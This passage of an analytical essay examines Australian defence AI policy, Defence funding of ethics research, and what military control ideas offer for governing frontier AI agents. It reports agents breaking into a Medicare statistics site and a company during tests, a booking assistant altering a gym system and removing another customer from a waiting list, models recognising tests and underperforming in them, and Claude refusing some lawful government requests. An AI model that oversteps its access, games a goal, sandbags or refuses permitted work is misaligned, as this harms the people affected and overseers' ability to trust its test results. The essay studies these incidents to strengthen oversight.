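The text supports their criticism. It sets no deadline for systems already in use to have an Accountable Officer, and no scale for deciding which risks are high. It leaves the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre to develop ways of monitoring compliance. The centre's job is also to "accelerate" Defence's use of AI, so the people checking whether a project follows the rules may be under pressure to help it move faster. Defence could reduce this conflict by having a separate office check the riskiest projects.

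An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the policy the right one but agrees that it gives little detail on implementation. Defence was still reviewing how to turn the principles into instructions for soldiers. According to the article, those instructions need to state what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI. Under the policy, an Australian official remains accountable, but Australia may not have the test results or know how the ally trained the software.

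Others worry that Defence is adopting AI faster than it can govern it. Turillazzi found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that much of the money for AI comes through the budgets for data, communications and command systems. Her related article in The Strategist, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), describes three dangers. Faster analysis could push leaders to make decisions in a crisis before they fully understand the situation. Operators could gradually stop assessing the evidence and simply confirm whatever the AI recommends. Rivals could also misread what Australia is doing, for instance if a Chinese commander cannot tell whether an Australian underwater drone is following conventional ships or nuclear-armed submarines.

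Turillazzi proposes mandatory pauses for human review of AI-assisted decisions, records that auditors can check, and a public statement of which decisions Australia will not automate. She notes that the US defence department already requires senior officials to review weapons that select and engage targets autonomously. The Australian policy has no such requirement, and adding one would be fairly easy. The pauses are harder to design, because one that prevents a mistaken escalation could also stop a ship from defending itself against a missile.

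Her evidence that adoption is outpacing governance is less complete than her title suggests. She relies mainly on planned spending, such as A$12 billion to A$15 billion for uncrewed systems, but much of that will pay for hulls, engines and sensors. She does not mention the policy Defence had released three months earlier. She also cites Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting, but it covers the review of weapons. The rules on precautions in attack would support her point better.

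Evidence from Defence supports her more directly. In iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*, Defence's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, reports a sharp increase in the use of AI over three months. In his first 12 weeks or so in the role, he and his colleagues had interviewed more than 60 people in the department who were working with AI, and he said that Defence now had a comprehensive picture of this work. If assembling that picture took so many interviews, Defence may previously have had trouble even identifying every system that needed an Accountable Officer.

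The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* criticises the policy from the opposite direction. It supports the risk-based approach but questions how the duties of traceability and accountability will work for electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radars and radios. An officer cannot approve each change made by a jammer that alters its signal many times a second, but could set limits on frequency, power and area beforehand, and the jammer could keep a log. The policy's proportionate controls seem flexible enough to allow this, though Defence should say so explicitly.

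### Whether Defence's money biases the findings

Defence has funded several of the academics in these debates, often through the TAS centre. It is unclear whether they would have reached different conclusions with another funder.

The most plausible danger is that funding determines which questions researchers ask. Companies led the TAS centre's projects, and most of its ethics research asked how Defence could use autonomous systems responsibly. A philosopher who wanted to ask whether Australia should give them up would probably have struggled to find a place in that programme. Even if every paper were honest and careful, the research as a whole would still contain far more about how to use these weapons than about whether to have them.

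Funding can also affect who does the research without changing anyone's views. Galliott gave up on a ban in 2015, more than three years before the ethics programme began, so the programme's money cannot have changed his mind. But his views may have made Defence keener to work with him, and researchers who oppose autonomous weapons may not apply for its funding. Either effect would make funded academics more favourable to these weapons than academics in general, even if nobody pressured them.

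Funding bias may appear more in recommendations than in data. In the cadet survey, Galliott and Wyatt overstated how many future officers were reluctant to work with the most autonomous robots, which is unlikely to have suited a funder keen on adoption. Yet they recommended familiarising cadets with the machines without first asking whether the reluctance was justified.

Universities have commercial interests too. UNSW promotes Breaker, a company from its Founders startup programme, to investors. Breaker's software lets one person direct a team of robots by voice, and the investment page advertises "active special forces deployments". UNSW also employs ethicists who study how people should control such machines. There is no evidence that Breaker has affected their work, but UNSW should disclose the connection if the ethicists ever evaluate Breaker's software.

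Universities' relationship with Defence is likely to continue. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026), the government has set up a centre to bring Defence, industry and universities together and speed up research for national security. The centre would be a good opportunity to protect independent ethics research from the start, for example by letting a panel outside Defence choose the projects.

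### What access makes possible

Working with Defence also lets researchers do things that outsiders can't. It let Galliott and Wyatt survey more than 800 cadets, and it let another team watch cadets use Athena AI. Copeland could write a review procedure knowing how military lawyers work and what information they receive. An academic without a security clearance might write a more independent procedure, but one that reviewers couldn't follow.

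Defence funding has not stopped researchers from criticising Defence either. Law and the Future of War made its complaint about "confused and convoluted" policy while the ethics programme was still receiving money through the TAS centre. Assaad has held fellowships with the TAS centre and the Australian Army Research Centre, according to the podcast Technology and Security. She also belongs to the research team for a Defence-funded project at the Australian National University on how AI could affect decisions to use force (Erskine 2025, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*). She still criticised Defence's policy in public. These cases are good evidence that Defence funding does not simply buy approval.

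These criticisms are weaker evidence against bias in the choice of questions, because the critics asked for clearer policy and better implementation, and Defence could provide both while acquiring more autonomous weapons. Stronger evidence would be a funded project that recommended cancelling a particular weapon, and that Defence let the researchers publish.

Requiring Defence's permission to publish can skew the published results, even if no researcher alters a finding. Suppose Defence commissions ten evaluations of a system, and five find it unsafe. If Defence keeps three of those five secret, the public sees five favourable results and two unfavourable ones, so the proportion of favourable results rises from 50% to 71%. Some secrecy is legitimate, since an enemy could exploit a weakness, but the public should at least know that ten evaluations took place.

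### How to find out

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer, and reviews of drug trials have generally found that trials paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often. The comparison with Defence is imperfect because a drug company profits from selling its product, while Defence has to fight with its weapons and so has a strong reason to learn whether they work. But a weapon can work as the army wants and still kill civilians, so research on harm to civilians needs the most protection.

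No comparable study of Australian research on military autonomy seems to exist. One could compare what researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed out published afterwards, since the two groups should have had similar views and abilities beforehand. A difference between funded and unfunded papers on the same question would be harder to interpret, because people who already approve of the weapons may be more likely to seek the money.

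Defence could make this possible by giving an independent researcher the rankings, in confidence, for grants awarded through open competition, such as the one Galliott received for research in the Indo-Pacific. The method would not work for the TAS centre's grant, because Defence awarded it without a competition. There might also be too few applicants for a firm conclusion.

Researchers could publish their questions and methods before collecting data, which would make it harder to drop an awkward result. Defence could publish a list of the ethics and safety studies it has funded and explain why any remain secret. It could also pay a second team, chosen by someone outside Defence, to repeat the most important tests using the same data. If the two teams disagreed about how often a drone endangered civilians, Defence would have a reason to delay buying it until someone had explained the disagreement.

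## What this work offers for controlling more capable AI

Most of the Australian research is about machines with one job, such as finding a radar or recognising a red cross. An AI agent built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, can do many jobs, such as booking a flight, writing software or looking up health statistics. It plans its own steps and carries them out with little supervision. Defence's policy on AI covers frontier models, but the researchers mostly had simpler software in mind, so their ideas need checking before anyone applies them to agents.

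| | Radar-hunting drone | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Destroy one type of radar in one valley | Whatever the user asks, by any steps the agent can find |
| Orders | One officer in one chain of command | Users, companies and other agents, which may not know of each other |
| Aims | None beyond the task, so failures are errors | May pursue the task in ways its operators would forbid |
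| Testing | On a range, before use | Sometimes on the open internet, where a mistake affects strangers |

The difference in tasks is partly manageable. Australian Department of Defence policy requires AI to "perform reliably against well-defined use cases", and Defence could meet this requirement by giving a general model a single job, such as summarising maintenance records. But the model's permissions determine what it can do, whatever its job description. A model that can only read the records and write a summary has a bounded task, but one that can also run code and send messages does not, even if its instructions mention only maintenance.

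The chain of command is a bigger problem. Under the policy, officers delegate authority down the chain, which makes sense when Defence controls the whole system. But when agents from different organisations deal with each other, no officer commands them all. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a study of this situation by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group. The new Australian AI Safety Institute, which analyses and tests advanced AI for the government, chose the study as its first publication.

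Some of the defence researchers considered machines with aims of their own. Sparrow imagined an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers for its own reasons, and Abbass and his co-editors considered machines that refuse orders. But the practical tools, such as the risk matrix and the nine-stage system of control, mostly treat bad outcomes as human error or malfunction.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare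 web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the site refused it certain information.

It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
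| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, was checking the report |

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

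A legal duty to report quickly could have removed most of the 29-day delay in reporting, but none of the longer 54-day delay in detection. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case.

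### Which defence measures would have helped

None of the Australian defence measures formally applied. Defence's policy covers only AI for Defence's own use, and a research agent is not a weapon, so it needs no Article 36 review. The measures could still work at an AI company, though some would have helped much more than others.

Naming an accountable person probably would not have stopped the agent, but it could have shortened the delay. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. A named executive with a duty to inform the government would have had a reason to phone someone. Named accountability also applies to more capable AI, because it depends on how an organisation works, not on the kind of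 machine it uses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that large organisations make a named executive accountable for the risks of the AI they use. Sparrow's objection still applies too, because naming someone in advance does not make it fair to blame them for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen.

Limits set before deployment would have been more useful. An agent can act faster than anyone can follow, which leaves its operators much like a commander whose drone is out of contact. A version of Devitt's advance control directive could have listed the websites the agent was allowed to use and required it to stop trying when a site refused access. Software can recognise such a refusal much more easily than a surrender. Websites usually send a standard code when they refuse a request, so a built-in veto could have ended the run.

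But websites refuse requests all the time, often because of a dead link or a login page, so an agent that gave up at every refusal would be nearly useless. A better limit would let it look for public data elsewhere but block any attempt to run instructions on someone else's server. The company would also need to enforce that limit outside the model, because the model might not follow an instruction. A filter on the agent's internet connection would work even then, provided the agent could not get past it. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, along with ways to halt them. Its advice on using agents for cyber defence says organisations should give them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

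Human attention is even scarcer at an AI company than in a drone squadron. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a billion runs include 100 serious breaches, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Checking the resulting million false alarms at five minutes each would keep about 42 people busy for a year, and only one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

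OpenAI therefore has AI models help with the review, which costs more than US$500,000 a day. This saves a lot of staff time, but people then have to judge how far to trust the reviewing model. The Australian experiments on advice from machines are directly relevant to that judgement, although none used a language model.

The argument for reviewing a system again when its function or effects change also applies to more capable AI, because old test results may be a poor guide to what the system can now do. An agent that could only read web pages needs a new review once it can run programs, even if the underlying model is the same.

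Reviews have to happen earlier, however. Weapons lawyers expect most of their evidence to come from tests, which take place before the weapon can hurt anyone outside the test range. The Medicare breach happened during OpenAI's own evaluation of an unreleased model. For an agent with internet access, someone needs to review the test before it starts, including what the agent could reach if it misbehaved.

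### Agents that find a way round

In another 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during a test. Discussing that incident, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that he would be careful about the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests a machine with a mind or motive of its own. His caution is sensible, but an agent can work against what people want without such a motive.

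In a smaller Australian case, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of an agent doing what the user requested in a way the user had not approved. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means finding a loophole that satisfies the wording of a goal but not its purpose.

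The tracking condition for meaningful human control describes this failure well. The assistant responded to one human reason, its user's wish for a place in the class, and ignored others, such as fairness to the person on the waiting list. Engineers could test for this as they would with the radar drone, by adding a bystander and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

The assumption that failures are random does not carry over to more capable AI. Suppose a website has 100 possible weak points, each with an independent 1% chance of being open. A faulty program that hits one of them by accident gets in 1% of the time, while an agent that tries them all gets in about 63% of the time. Risk estimates based on random faults can therefore be far too low for a system that keeps searching until something works.

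Defence researchers study opponents who search for weaknesses, such as an enemy who alters a red cross so that software misses it, but in their examples the opponent is outside the system. Computer security specialists are more used to threats from inside an organisation, and would not give a new employee access to everything just because they had good references. Their approach is probably the better model for an AI agent.

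### Models that recognise a test

A drone that reliably detects people on a test range should also do so elsewhere in similar conditions. A language model, however, might detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the scenario is too neat, and behave differently. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) mentions experiments in which AI systems deceived users, avoided controls, and detected tests and underperformed in them.

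This undermines the statistical evidence from a clean test record. The earlier calculation that 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 assumes that every trial is informative. If a model recognises some tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, those trials provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials out of 3,000 | What a clean record shows about use |
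|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | Below 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | Below about 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | Nothing |

Testers usually do not know which row applies to them. Running more trials of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises 99% of 3,000 tests would probably recognise 99% of 30,000.

Deliberate underperformance causes a different problem, because it hides what a model can do. A government that applied strict rules only to models above some level of ability could wrongly exempt such a model.

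People also behave better during an inspection, and armies have some experience with this. Planting wrong targets among real ones during an exercise works only if operators cannot tell them apart. AI companies could similarly mix test cases into a model's ordinary work and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in formal tests. The test cases would have to be realistic enough that the model cannot distinguish them from real work, which will get harder as models improve.

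DARPA's ASIMOV programme requires that testers can read a system's intermediate steps, which would help a little. If a model's written reasoning includes the possibility that it is in a test, testers should not count its good behaviour as evidence. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so a transcript with no mention of testing does not show that the model failed to recognise the test.

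If a model breaks into a website during an evaluation, the result shows that it is capable of doing so, whether or not it detected the evaluation. A developer can use this kind of test to rule a model out, but needs evidence from monitored use before relying on a pass.

### When a company sets the limits

Australia's system of control starts with the government deciding what its forces may use a weapon for. A company that supplies a frontier model may have its own views on those uses. In 2026, this led to a legal fight between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

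Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). It argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported.

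President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but said Hegseth's department was free to choose another supplier.

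On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain, under a law that applies even if the supplier has no malicious intent. According to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, the court accepted that commanders could reasonably worry that the model might not do a lawful task when they needed it. The California ruling still stood then.

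Neither court had to decide whether a frontier model is reliable enough to choose targets. The dispute shows that a company's limits are a fairly weak form of arms control. They cover only its own models, and a department that dislikes the limits can look for a competitor with fewer objections. The company can also change its terms, and voters have no say in them.

The department's preferred wording, "all lawful purposes", sets a real limit, but military lawyers would mostly decide what it means, usually in secret. Critics of Article 36 reviews make the same complaint about states that judge their own weapons. A statute or treaty would bind the military whichever company supplied the model, so the dispute strengthens the case for public rules, whether or not they match Anthropic's terms.

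Replacing a supplier may also take time. The Week cites a Washington Post report that the US military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the government said it would move away from Anthropic, because the model was deeply embedded in military systems. A country that builds its planning software around an American model would lack sovereign capability, one of the topics in the 2019 Australian ethics method. Australia would also have less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

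In the appeals case, PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had also turned down some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. A commander can learn the limits in a contract in advance, but may be surprised by a refusal in the middle of a task. As with the refusals that Abbass and his co-editors discussed, much depends on accuracy. Before relying on such a model, a military could measure how often it refuses lawful requests and how often it carries out unlawful ones, much as it would measure the errors of a software veto.

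### People in both fields

Kate Devitt, who now uses the name S. Kate Conroy (ANZSOG, *Dr S. Kate Conroy*), is the clearest link between defence ethics and AI safety research in Australia. In June 2026, Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that she would lead the institute while remaining the air force's lead for responsible AI. She was previously chief scientist of the TAS centre, according to ASPI's *S. Kate Conroy*.

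Other people have also moved between the subjects. In *From code to command*, Hammond-Errey introduces Zena Assaad's work as research on AI safety, particularly in trusted autonomous systems. Toby Walsh now criticises AI companies as well as weapons. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, he said the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening, and called for tougher oversight. After the October hearing, he wrote that the parliamentary committee should have asked OpenAI harder questions. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that the committee's deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied them.

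The vocabulary has also spread beyond weapons. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and other leaders signed a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. The statement is ambiguous in the same way as Australia's statements on weapons, because it does not specify who must control what, or when.

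Links between the institutions are harder to see. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* describes work on frontier models and agents, and lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the science agency CSIRO and the intelligence community as partners. It does not list the Department of Defence, though this does not rule out cooperation. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes the institute as a branch of the department with $29.8 million over four years and no statutory powers. That is about $7 million a year, roughly what Defence gave the TAS centre a year.

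The institute's small role was evident during the Medicare breach. It learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. That same day, an official in a minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute and was told it had not.

The government has since proposed a larger role for the institute. On 10 November 2026 it announced plans to regulate frontier AI companies through a law it expects to introduce in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says companies would have to manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that a new regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would assess the models. The government has not yet decided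 which companies and models the law would cover.

Australia would then require more openness from AI companies than from Defence, which can use a weapon without any outside evaluation. Military secrecy justifies part of this difference, but much less when Defence buys a commercial model from the same companies. The institute could test those models as Defence plans to configure them, and give the results to the Accountable Officer and the lawyers reviewing any weapon that contains them. Because Conroy also works for the air force, someone else at the institute should sign off on those tests.
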